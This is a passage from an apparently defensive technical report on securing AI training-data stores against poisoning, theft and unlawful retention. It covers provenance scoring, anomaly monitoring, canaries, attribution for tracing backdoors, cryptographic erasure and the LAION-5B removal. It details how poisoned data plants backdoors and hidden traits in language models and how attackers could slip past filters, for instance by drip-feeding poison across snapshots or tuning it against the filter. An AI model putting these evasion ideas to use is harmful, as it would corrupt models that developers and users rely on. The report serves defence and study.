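In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested provenance weighting on an AI agent's memory, which stores past conversations and retrieves relevant ones later, so this test too involves retrieval rather than training. It had 120 questions about earlier chats. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary language, such as the wrong number of music playlists. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the entries and cut the agent's accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. A four-stage filter that checked the content of new entries rejected none of them.

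The memory system ranks entries by a weighted sum that includes similarity to the question and trust in the entry's source. Genuine entries had a trust value of 0.7 and the false ones 0. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry outranks a genuine one when:

lead in similarity > (trust weight × 0.7) / similarity weight

The false memories used the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32.

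| Setting | Similarity weight | Trust weight | Lead needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provenance weighting | – | – | – | 0.300 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.317 |
| Higher trust weight | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 0.475 |

The default trust weight made no statistically detectable difference, because the false memories had nearly twice the lead they needed. Raising the weight recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. Karunanidhi had chosen the default by intuition, and he reports its failure even though his company makes the system.

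In this first test every untrusted entry was false, so the trust label alone showed which entries were false. Karunanidhi therefore ran another test in which about 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless. The higher trust weight raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. But none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer to a question, so ranking them lower also removed distractions.

A third test had no poison, but the entries containing the right answers came from an untrusted source. Without provenance weighting, the agent answered 103 of the 120 questions correctly. With the higher weight, it answered 5 correctly, because the weight effectively excluded every untrusted entry and the agent retrieved none of the entries with the answers. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved entries can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering those entries' scores, but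 has not tested this.

### What carries over to training

These accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a provenance score would protect a training run. Retrieval picks a few documents to answer one question, so a poisoned document has to outrank clean ones. A model trains on millions of documents, and the poisoned ones don't have to outrank the others. Training also has no question from which to calculate relevance, so a developer would have to replace that part of the formula, perhaps with a quality score.

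The risk of losing useful data does apply to the invented store. Its conversations have the least trustworthy origin, but they are the only documents that show what users ask the chatbot for. Removing them because of a low score might harm the developer more than the poison would.

Down-weighting is also less effective against a backdoor than it sounds, because Souly and colleagues found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share. If a low score halves a crawled page's chance of entering the snapshot, an attacker who plants 250 poisoned pages would get only about 125 in, which might be too few. But the attacker could make up the difference by planting 500. Keeping only 1% of the crawl would force the attacker to plant 25,000 pages, but would also leave the developer with only 700,000 of its 70 million pages.

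Hu and colleagues recommend favoring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. But they consider monitoring a finished agent's behavior more practical, since no developer can guarantee clean data.

### Telling the model where text came from

A developer can also give the model each document's source and let it learn how the sources differ. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model read the name but was not trained to predict it. For the last 10% of training they left the names out, so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of one trained normally on 240 billion.

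Replacing the website names with random-looking codes worked just as well, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports better results with full web addresses than with website names alone.

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn which sources are more reliable. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment with two made-up news outlets that gave conflicting descriptions of various chatbots. The training data also contained examples without a source, which agreed with one outlet more often than with the other. The model learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers. However, an attacker could avoid a bad reputation by running a site that is accurate on everything except the target subject.

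Nobody appears to have published a test of whether source labels protect pre-training against poison. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a backdoor became much weaker when the training examples included an instruction describing it, even if the instruction called the trigger only "an unusual token". Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective. Source labels such as web addresses do not mention one either, which is a reason to doubt that they would stop a backdoor on their own.

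A label meant to contain bad behaviour could also bring it out. If a model links the behaviour to a particular source, a user might trigger it by typing that source's name. Gao and colleagues found that putting the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, before a question lowered scores on all four tests they report, while the name of a trivia site raised them.

Labels may be more useful once a developer has noticed a problem. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to link their answers to tags for their source datasets. A developer can use the tags to find the dataset that taught a bad behaviour and then, without retraining the model, make it refuse to answer from that dataset.

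### Forged labels and poisoned trusted sources

All these methods need accurate records of origin, which an insider with write access may be able to change. Signatures can protect a record from later changes, but not from a mistake or a lie in the original entry. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the records, and Karunanidhi makes the same assumption about trust labels.

A label can also mislead without being forged. Karunanidhi cites Louck, who argues that an attacker can hide the origin of untrusted text by having an agent summarise it, so that the summary appears to come from the agent. The same could happen in the invented store if a model rewrote crawled pages and the store recorded the model as the source. The rewritten pages should score no higher than the originals.

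An accurate label also doesn't help when the poison comes through a trusted source. The comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied belong to ordinary websites, so a stranger's comment on a newspaper's site would get the newspaper's score. The developer could score comments separately from articles, but text extraction often combines them into one document. The licensed archive has a similar weakness, because the publisher may have printed something false or malicious by mistake.

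### Many sources working together

An attacker can also control several sources. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion for later work. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) addresses collusion with a method that needs no trusted set. The method measures the discrepancy between each pair of sources and keeps a source only if it is close to at least half of the others. The paper proves that this works as long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupt and each supplies enough data, even if the corrupt ones cooperate.

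They also prove that merging all the data before training cannot give this protection. If a quarter of the sources are corrupt, then on some tasks any method that merges first has more than a 5% chance of an error rate above 4%, however much data it has. A record of which source supplied each example is therefore valuable in itself. Adding more sources doesn't solve the problem if the corrupt share stays the same, because each source also has to supply more data.

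The proof assumes that all honest sources supply the same kind of data, which is not true of books, web pages and conversations. It also depends on what counts as a source. If the developer treats every chatbot account as a separate source, an attacker can create a thousand sources by opening a thousand accounts. Those sources would still make up a tiny part of the store, but they could be the majority on an obscure subject. Grouping accounts that share a payment card or a network address would make this harder, though it might group honest users at one university.

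### Known origin, useful data and newcomers

Even a correct record of origin does not show whether a document will improve the model. Armstrong (2026) treated these as separate questions in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, a study of text written by language models. A classifier correctly identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 29.0% after another model rewrote the passages in a different style. A developer who has lost the record of origin therefore cannot count on identifying the source from the text.

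Armstrong then used a similar classifier to choose training data. In each of three rounds, a model wrote 160 passages and trained on 80 of them. Repeated training of this kind makes a model worse, and Armstrong tested whether source information could slow the decline. Perplexity on human writing rose by an average of 7.37 points per round when Armstrong chose the passages by source score, 7.54 when he used a different score and 7.39 when he chose at random. There was no sign that knowing the source helped, though the study was too small to rule out a difference of about one point per round between the two scores.

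Scores based on past quality also disadvantage new and minority sources, which have little history to judge. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) describes a program that uses the history of Wikipedia edits to estimate how reliable a source is. The English version performed about as well as those for other languages when it had little data. It did about 10% better with nearly all of the available English data. A developer who used such a program might therefore judge sources in smaller languages less accurately, even if the sources were just as good.

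Scores based on agreement are similarly biased against original reports, such as those from a small town's only newspaper. If a low score keeps such a source out of the store, reviewers never read it, so it cannot build a record of good quality.

One remedy is to give unknown sources a middling score and reserve a small part of each snapshot for them. But an attacker can start a new website as easily as anyone else, so reviewers should check a larger share of documents from new sources than of the rest. If 1% of the invented store's crawl came from new sites, it would include 700,000 such pages, far more than a small team could read.

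## What can anomaly monitoring catch?

A small team cannot read 700,000 pages from new websites, so a developer needs programs that pick out the documents most worth reading. Anomaly monitoring is an automatic search for anything unusual. Content monitoring checks the data itself for signs such as garbled text or a sudden change in the labels. Activity monitoring checks how people and programs use the store, and can flag an account that copies far more data than usual.

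### Comparing snapshots

The simplest content monitoring is a schema check, which confirms that every record has the right fields and only allowed values. In the invented store, every crawled page should have a web address and a date, and every reviewed conversation should have the label "good answer" or "bad answer". The NSA and its partner agencies recommend checking metadata for completeness and consistency before training. A schema check finds errors from broken programs and clumsy edits, but it would miss the contractor's 300 relabelled refusals because "bad answer" is an allowed label.

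A distribution check compares totals and averages between snapshots. Whether it catches the contractor depends on how the developer groups the data. Suppose reviewers have labelled 100,000 conversations, including 400 in which the chatbot refused to help with fraud:

| Group | Labelled "bad answer" before | Labelled "bad answer" after |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 reviewed conversations | 20.0% | 20.3% |
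| The 400 refusals to help with fraud | 5% | 80% |

The change stands out among the fraud refusals, though it is easy to overlook in the data as a whole. Since nobody knows in advance which group an attacker will choose, the program has to track many. If it tracks 10,000 groups and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of setting off an alarm in an ordinary week, it will produce about ten false alarms a week, which is manageable. The same check could reveal that somebody had deleted thousands of warnings about an insecure way to store passwords, but it would miss 250 poisoned pages scattered across a crawl of 70 million.

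### How a spectral signature works

To find individual documents, a program can give each one an outlier score that measures how far it lies from the others. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced a well-known way to do this for images, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code. The method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
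2. Take all the examples with one label and record the list of numbers that the model computes for each. This list is the example's representation.
3. Subtract the group's average from each representation.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.
5. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction, remove the highest scorers and train again.

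Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Here the average is (3, 3):

| Document | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| B | (1, 4) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| C | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| D | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| E (poisoned) | (7, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |
| F (poisoned) | (7, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

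The documents vary much more in their first number than in their second, so each score is the square of the first number. The two poisoned documents score highest because the trigger they share pushed them in the same direction.

In the original experiments, 250 corrupted images were enough to make a model misclassify more than 90% of images containing the trigger. Removing the highest-scoring images brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean model's. But the dataset had only 5,000 images per label, so the corrupted images made up about 5% of their label. In the invented store, 250 documents would be 0.00025% of the total.

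This difference matters because the method looks for the direction with the most variation. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies at distance d from the rest, the poison adds this much variance in its direction:

added variance = ε × (1 − ε) × d²

For the added variance to match the ordinary variance of the data, the poisoned images would have to lie about 5 standard deviations from the other images, and the 250 documents about 630 from the other documents. Splitting the store into smaller groups, such as one per website, would help only if the poison were concentrated in a few of those groups.

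Anomaly monitoring can miss poisoned data that resembles clean data, even when it makes up a large share of the data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), a detection method called spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers had specified which category to search. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that outlier filters assume poisoned data lies far from clean data, but attackers can design poisoned data that lies close to it.

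*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes poisoning attacks that evade several common anomaly detectors. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. However, many earlier attacks, designed without such detectors in mind, failed against them. Outlier filters are therefore still useful against attackers who don't plan for them.

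### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a better filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the hypothetical store contains 250 poisoned documents, the filter will flag about 248 of them, along with about a million harmless ones. About one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. One person working full time and spending a minute on each flagged document would need more than eight years to read them all.

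The developer could instead discard everything the filter flags. This would remove only 1% of the store, far less than ordinary quality filters do, and leave two or three poisoned documents, probably too few for a backdoor. The loss would be more serious if the false alarms mostly fell on one subject. A filter trained to spot malicious code, for example, might remove most of the crawl's pages about computer security.

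An attacker can respond by sending more:

documents needed = documents that must get through / (1 − share caught)

To get 250 poisoned documents past this filter, the attacker needs 25,000, but that many would be easier to notice. They would make up 2.4% of all flagged documents, so a reviewer who read 200 flagged documents at random could expect to see about five. In the smaller attack, the same reviewer would have about a 5% chance of seeing any.

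This calculation assumes that the filter misses documents at random. But an attacker who finds one style of writing that gets through can write all 250 documents in that style, so someone who can test documents against the filter might need far fewer than 25,000.

Banerjee and Aarne use the same formula in their estimate for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the filter caught 99% of the poison instead of 99.9%, an attacker would have to supply only 29 million tokens, or 0.000029% of the training data. They assume that the filter never flags harmless text, though they acknowledge that real filters do. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

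The less certain part of Banerjee and Aarne's estimate is the amount of poison that must get through. They take it from Souly and colleagues' experiment, but their hypothetical model has 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model tested. The experiment also left open whether more sophisticated attacks need more poison. If they do, filters would have a better chance of stopping them than the estimate suggests.

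### Poison that looks ordinary

Some recent attacks leave very little for a filter to detect. *Phantom Transfer* used a model that was instructed to be brief and to love a certain target, such as the United Kingdom, while answering tens of thousands of general requests, such as explaining a technical term. The researchers then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to give short answers, but models trained on it often named the target when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion.

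The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on data processed by various defences. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of examples at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
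| Classifier trained on the poison itself | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did no better than random deletion. The language model flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Paraphrasing weakened the attack considerably for three targets, but not for the UK.

The experiment's design partly explains these failures. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so outlier detectors had no clean majority to compare the poison with. The attackers had also screened their examples with GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the defenders used as a reviewer. A real attacker could do this too, but might not know which model the developer uses. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

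The attack also requires a large share of the training data, so scattered web pages would be a poor way to carry it out. A supplier whose model writes most of the answers in a fine-tuning set could do it much more easily.

Inductive backdoors also give a reviewer little to search for, because the model infers both the trigger and the bad behaviour from examples that contain neither. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no way to detect them. But *Phantom Transfer* tested its filters on two other datasets from the same research by Betley and colleagues, which also rely on the model to generalise. One used facts about Hitler to make a model adopt his persona. A language model that knew about the attacks flagged every poisoned example in both datasets, while a check for unusual word frequencies found all the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other. Poison that works indirectly can therefore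 still be recognisable to a reviewer who knows what to look for.

Pre-training data can carry indirect poison too. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither appeared in the training data, so searching the store for them would find nothing. Fewer than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned, and the models did as well as before on standard tests. The researchers wanted a way to prove that someone had trained on a particular dataset, but an attacker could use the same technique.

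### Subliminal learning

*Phantom Transfer* grew out of earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove any answers that refer to cats and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names cats.

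The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights, and only with suitable settings. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, 50.4% of a student's answers named wolves when it had the same instructions as in training, compared with 12.9% when it had none.

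Still, a developer should not rely on this fragility. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect in models that had seemed resistant by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's instructions. They also developed a detection method, SALVE, which searches for the instruction that best explains a dataset. SALVE adjusts a list of numbers that stands in for the instruction until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that improve the model's predictions.

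SALVE recovered an instruction naming the right animal from lists of numbers alone in 18 of 20 runs. It also worked on datasets that had failed to change the student. In another test, the researchers selected 25,000 real pairs of better and worse answers that would make a model flatter its users or become malicious. SALVE described the hidden trait in at least one of three runs for almost every model tested, and it almost never gave a false alarm on randomly chosen pairs.

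Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 2, 10 and 6 units towards skill at arithmetic, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units towards a love of owls. The change towards arithmetic is larger on average but varies much more. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.6 for arithmetic and 150 for owls, so the hidden trait stands out. Exaggerating the change towards owls then makes the model bring them up in unrelated conversations.

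Banerjee and Aarne wrote that no technique could detect subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer. That is now out of date for subliminal learning, but Egan and colleagues tested their method only on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model, and it needs several datasets from the same teacher. The SALVE paper warns that a single instruction may describe only a dataset's most obvious effect. Its method would therefore suit a supplier's fine-tuning set much better than a web crawl with 250 poisoned pages.

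A developer can also question the finished model. In *Phantom Transfer*, a reviewing model using direct questions flagged the ordinary poisoned models as suspicious every time, but also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. It did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

### Watching how people use the store

Activity monitoring doesn't depend on recognising poison. In the invented store, a program could raise an alarm when:

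- a contractor who usually opens 300 conversations a week copies two million in a night;
- an account that has only ever cleaned web pages starts changing labels;
- someone creates an access key with permission to write to every file;
- hundreds of new chatbot accounts submit nearly identical conversations.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) recommends continuous monitoring and a record of which users handled which data. This is standard advice in computer security, but published measurements of how well it works for training data are hard to find.

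Harmless activity can also look suspicious. The joint guidance gives the example of staff opening files they had never used before a merger. An attacker can also avoid detection by using an account whose normal activity is already unusual. The program that trains the model reads the whole snapshot, so a thief with the program's key could copy everything without exceeding the account's usual volume. An alarm for that account should depend on which computer the requests come from and whether a training run is scheduled.

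Someone also has to follow up the alarms, which Microsoft failed to do when its scanner found the exposed storage link.

### Planted test records

Banerjee and Aarne would test a filter by planting malicious samples, known as canaries. Planting more canaries lets the test detect smaller faults. Suppose the filter should catch 99% of poisoned code, and the developer plants 100 canaries in each new crawl. A filter working as intended would miss five or more only about 0.3% of the time. If an insider had weakened it to catch only 90%, it would miss five or more about 98% of the time. Five misses would therefore be a good threshold for an alarm.

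The test works only if the people who maintain the filter cannot identify the samples. Otherwise an insider could write a rule that blocks those 100 documents but lets similar ones through. A separate team should choose new samples each time and keep a list of their hashes, so that the training program can remove any samples that the filter misses.

Planted records can also reveal theft. The developer could hide a fake access key in a conversation that nobody has a reason to open. If anyone tries to use the key, someone has probably read or copied that conversation. The fake record must stay out of training, or a user might later extract the key from the model and cause a false alarm by trying it.

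### Drift or attack?

Data changes even without an attack, for example when people ask chatbots about new products or websites adopt new designs. The joint guidance suggests that gradual change is more likely to be this ordinary drift, while "abrupt and dramatic" change is more likely to come from an attack, because attackers often want to alter a model's performance quickly and significantly.

The rule applies to a system already in use and the data it receives, and even there it is a weak guide. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, an abrupt change that is not malicious. A backdoor may cause no visible change in performance.

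In a training data store, an attacker can also use the rule to work out how to avoid suspicion. Someone who wants 250 poisoned pages in the crawl could add ten to each of 25 snapshots, so that each snapshot would look almost the same as the one before it. If the developer keeps replacing the old baseline with the latest snapshot, the monitoring program will even treat the earlier poisoned pages as normal.

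The contractor could also avoid standing out by spreading the changes over many weeks. Suppose each reviewer rechecks 400 conversations a week and normally changes about 20 from "good answer" to "bad answer". Ten extra changes a week would bring the contractor's total to about 30. In a team of 200 honest reviewers, about four would reach 30 by chance in any given week.

Running totals make this attack much easier to see. After 30 weeks, the contractor would have made about 900 changes instead of the expected 600, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 70. An honest reviewer with stricter standards could produce the same total, so someone would still have to read the conversations. The developer should also compare each snapshot with the same old snapshot, which an append-only store makes possible. Neither measure helps with the 250 web pages, because the pages are too small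 a part of the crawl to change any broad average.

### Choosing what to monitor

| Attack | Content monitoring | Activity monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Crude poison in web pages | Often works, especially when the attacker sends many copies | Little help, because the crawler behaves normally |
| Ordinary-looking poison from a supplier | Weak, though SALVE may reveal a strong trait in a small dataset | Little help, because the delivery is authorised |
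| An insider relabels or deletes data | Works if the developer tracks the right groups | Works if the changes are unusual for that account |
| An insider weakens a filter | Planted samples can reveal it | Can raise an alarm when someone edits the filter |
| Someone copies the data | No help, because the data does not change | The best chance of noticing, unless the thief's account often reads in bulk |

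This favours spending the most effort on the fine-tuning data. It is small enough that people can read much of it and developers can run resource-intensive tests such as SALVE, and relatively few accounts should be able to change it. Developers can tolerate losing whatever a good filter flags in the web crawl, but should assume that some well-written poisoned text will remain.

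## What happens when something in the store must be removed?

An append-only store keeps everything, including poisoned pages, leaked passwords and images that are illegal to possess. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can also require an organisation to erase their personal data in many circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent.

The developer may want to keep a poisoned page in a restricted folder as evidence, and the owner of a leaked password can revoke it. But the developer must completely delete an illegal image or a record covered by a valid erasure request. The locks that prevent an attacker from deleting old versions also prevent the developer from deleting them.

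### A removal from start to finish

Suppose Maria asks the developer to erase the conversation in which she gave her phone number. A search by account finds the original. But the cleaning program made a second version with a different hash, and a contractor may have copied that version into a fine-tuning set. The developer needs provenance records to connect these copies to the original.

The next step is to list the snapshots and models involved. A program can find the snapshots by looking up each copy's hash in the old manifests. If every training run recorded the root hash of its snapshot, the developer also knows which models could have been trained on the conversation. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) describe a more detailed system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*. It logs how and when each example was used, then commits the logs to a blockchain through a Merkle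 root. They tested it on medical data, not on a large language model.

The developer should then block further use, because erasing every copy may take weeks and another training run could start in the meantime. The developer can do this in minutes by adding the hashes to the list of withdrawn items. For a poisoned web page, the developer should also block the address, or the next crawl may bring back a slightly different copy with a new hash.

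After erasing the copies and deciding what to do about the models, the developer records the removal without repeating what it removed:

```
entry:      113,006,552
time:       24 November 2026, 10:15
action:     erase one record and its copies
reason:     request from the person concerned
record:     7f3a... (a random number, not her account)
snapshots:  versions 9 to 14
models:     two, named in a restricted file
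approved:   privacy-2, storage-5
```

### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Maria can say what she wants removed, but a developer who discovers a backdoor may have only one bad answer from the model to go on, and has to work out which of 100 million documents caused it.

The most direct test is to remove a group of documents, retrain, and see whether the bad behaviour stops. Retraining repeatedly takes a lot of computation, as *DATE-LM* (2025) notes, so practical methods estimate the effect of removal instead. One such method, Poison Forensics, repeatedly sorts the training data into clusters and discards the clusters that seem unconnected to the bad behaviour. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Poison Forensics works less well when the training data is unbalanced.

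Removing groups of data to find the source of a backdoor can mislead, even with exact retraining. Suppose an attacker scattered 500 poisoned pages across the crawl. Removing either half of the crawl would leave about 250, enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so neither half would look responsible. *UTrace* (2024), a study of systems in which many users contribute data, proves that retraining from scratch without a suspect's data can fail to expose a poisoner.

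Influence estimates avoid retraining. For a bad answer q and a training document d, the usual score is:

score(d, q) = g(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(d)

Here g(q) is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, the direction of weight change that alters that loss fastest. g(d) is the corresponding gradient for the document. H describes how the loss curves, which corrects for some weights being more sensitive than others. A document scores highly if training on it would push the weights in a direction that also makes the bad answer more likely.

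Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested such estimates by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were the right ones. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that resembled the question but taught something else reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. These results are discouraging for tracing a backdoor, because an attacker would normally use many documents to plant one. Keyword search did well throughout, but the invented facts contained unusual words that made the right documents easy to find.

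The researchers found two causes. The methods average over a whole document, although only a few tokens express the fact, and they give little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. The standard gradient contains a factor of (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives a token, so a token with p = 0.99 counts a fiftieth as much as one with p = 0.5. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one difficult test, the simplest method went from 1% to 100%.

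Other methods compare the model's internal state instead of changes to its weights. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on data that was 5% poisoned and used each method to pick the 100 examples most responsible for a backdoor. Almost 100% of the examples picked with their own method were poisoned, compared with 3% to 10% for the gradient-based methods, which is close to chance. Poison is easier to find when it makes up 5% of the data, though, and the 250 poisoned documents in the invented store would be 20,000 times rarer.

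Deleting a document with a high influence score may not help. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

### Searching for the source

Retrieval-based attribution starts from the bad answer and searches for training documents that resemble it. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for coding assistants. A language model first describes what is unsafe about the reported code. A search program then picks the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks each for the same flaw.

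The team hid 20 poisoned files, or 140 for one type of attack, among 80,000 clean ones. Their system missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Poison Forensics missed 17% to 89%. The attacks worked 17% to 89% of the time before the team removed the files their system had flagged, and at most 3% of the time afterward. Each trace cost about 33 cents.

In one case the system also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. A developer can delete 40 good files out of 80,000 with little loss, but should not accuse their authors on the basis of a flag. An attacker could also report a bad answer that the model never gave, to make the developer delete legitimate code. Gao and colleagues suggest that a person should review reports first.

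Retrieval is much less reliable when the answer does not closely match its source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles, asked the models about them, and tried to find the article behind each answer. The table shows how often a correct source was among the top ten results.

| How they asked the question | Best existing search method | Their trained ranking model |
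|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| With many words swapped for others | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |

They describe such tools as aids for a human auditor, and warn that a high rank doesn't prove a document is the cause. The test is also easier than a clean-up because one correct article in the top ten counted as a success, whereas someone removing a backdoor needs to find nearly all the poison. Retrieval also has little signal to use when the poison doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes, as in *Phantom Transfer*.

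### Deleting the key instead of the file

Once the developer knows which records to remove, it still has to erase them from storage that forbids deletion. One solution is to encrypt each record before storing it and keep the keys in a separate system that allows deletion. When the developer deletes a record's key, the encrypted record remains, but nobody can read it. This also works for backups and old snapshots, as long as they contain only the encrypted version. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend a similar technique, cryptographic erase, for whole drives before an organisation reuses or discards them.

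The method works only if the keys are specific enough:

| One key for | What deleting the key removes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The whole store | All 100 million documents | No use for a single request |
| Each user | All of Maria's conversations | Cannot remove just one |
| Each document | One conversation | 100 million keys to protect |

The keys take up no more space than the documents' hashes. The developer has to choose this design at the start, because the developer cannot later encrypt a readable file that a lock already protects. When deleting a key, the developer must also delete every copy of it, including those in backups of the key system. Deleting the key does not remove readable copies made during training or copies that a thief has already decrypted.

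A deletion marker is simpler, but it only hides a record. This keeps a poisoned page out of training but does not satisfy an erasure request, because an administrator can still read the record.

### What the remaining hash gives away

Erasing a document need not break the hash tree that protects the others. If the developer erases D3 from the eight-document tree described earlier but keeps its hash, H3, anyone can still calculate the root:

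```
H34 = hash(H3 + H4)
H14 = hash(H12 + H34)
H18 = hash(H14 + H58)    still matches the signed root
```

An attacker could try to pass off an unauthorised deletion as a lawful one. The checking program should therefore accept a missing document only if the log contains an approved removal entry for it.

The hash that remains can itself be personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its 2025 guidelines on blockchains that hashing personal data does not by itself make it anonymous. The hash is still personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person. Chen and colleagues' system, for example, replaces each user's identifier with its plain SHA-256 hash. If the identifiers were email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

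Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents such guessing here too, as long as the developer deletes that value along with the record. Hashing the encrypted record works similarly once the developer deletes the key. The hash alone would then reveal almost nothing, but a log entry that still linked it to Maria's account would remain personal data.

### LAION-5B

The best-documented large removal concerns LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion links to web images, with captions. The non-profit LAION compiled it from pages in Common Crawl's archive, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel had compared the images with hashes of known illegal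 ones and used classifiers to find others. According to 404 Media, Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION said Article 17 of the GDPR also required immediate deletion of this material. It urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

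The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. Child protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known illegal images and links (LAION, 2024). LAION had already computed hashes of the images in its own dataset in March 2023 to guard against tampering, in response to Carlini and colleagues' work on poisoning. It compared the two sets of hashes and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them.

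LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to illegal images known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. But the true number could be higher, because LAION relied on exact hashes, which would miss a known image that a website had resized or recompressed. LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that a classifier and keyword filter had marked as likely unsafe, and these may have included some of the links that the hashes missed.

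Publishing a list of the removed links would have shown people where to find the images. Owners of old copies can instead compare their lists with the new list and delete everything missing from the new one. This comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal, because tens of millions of harmless links were also removed.

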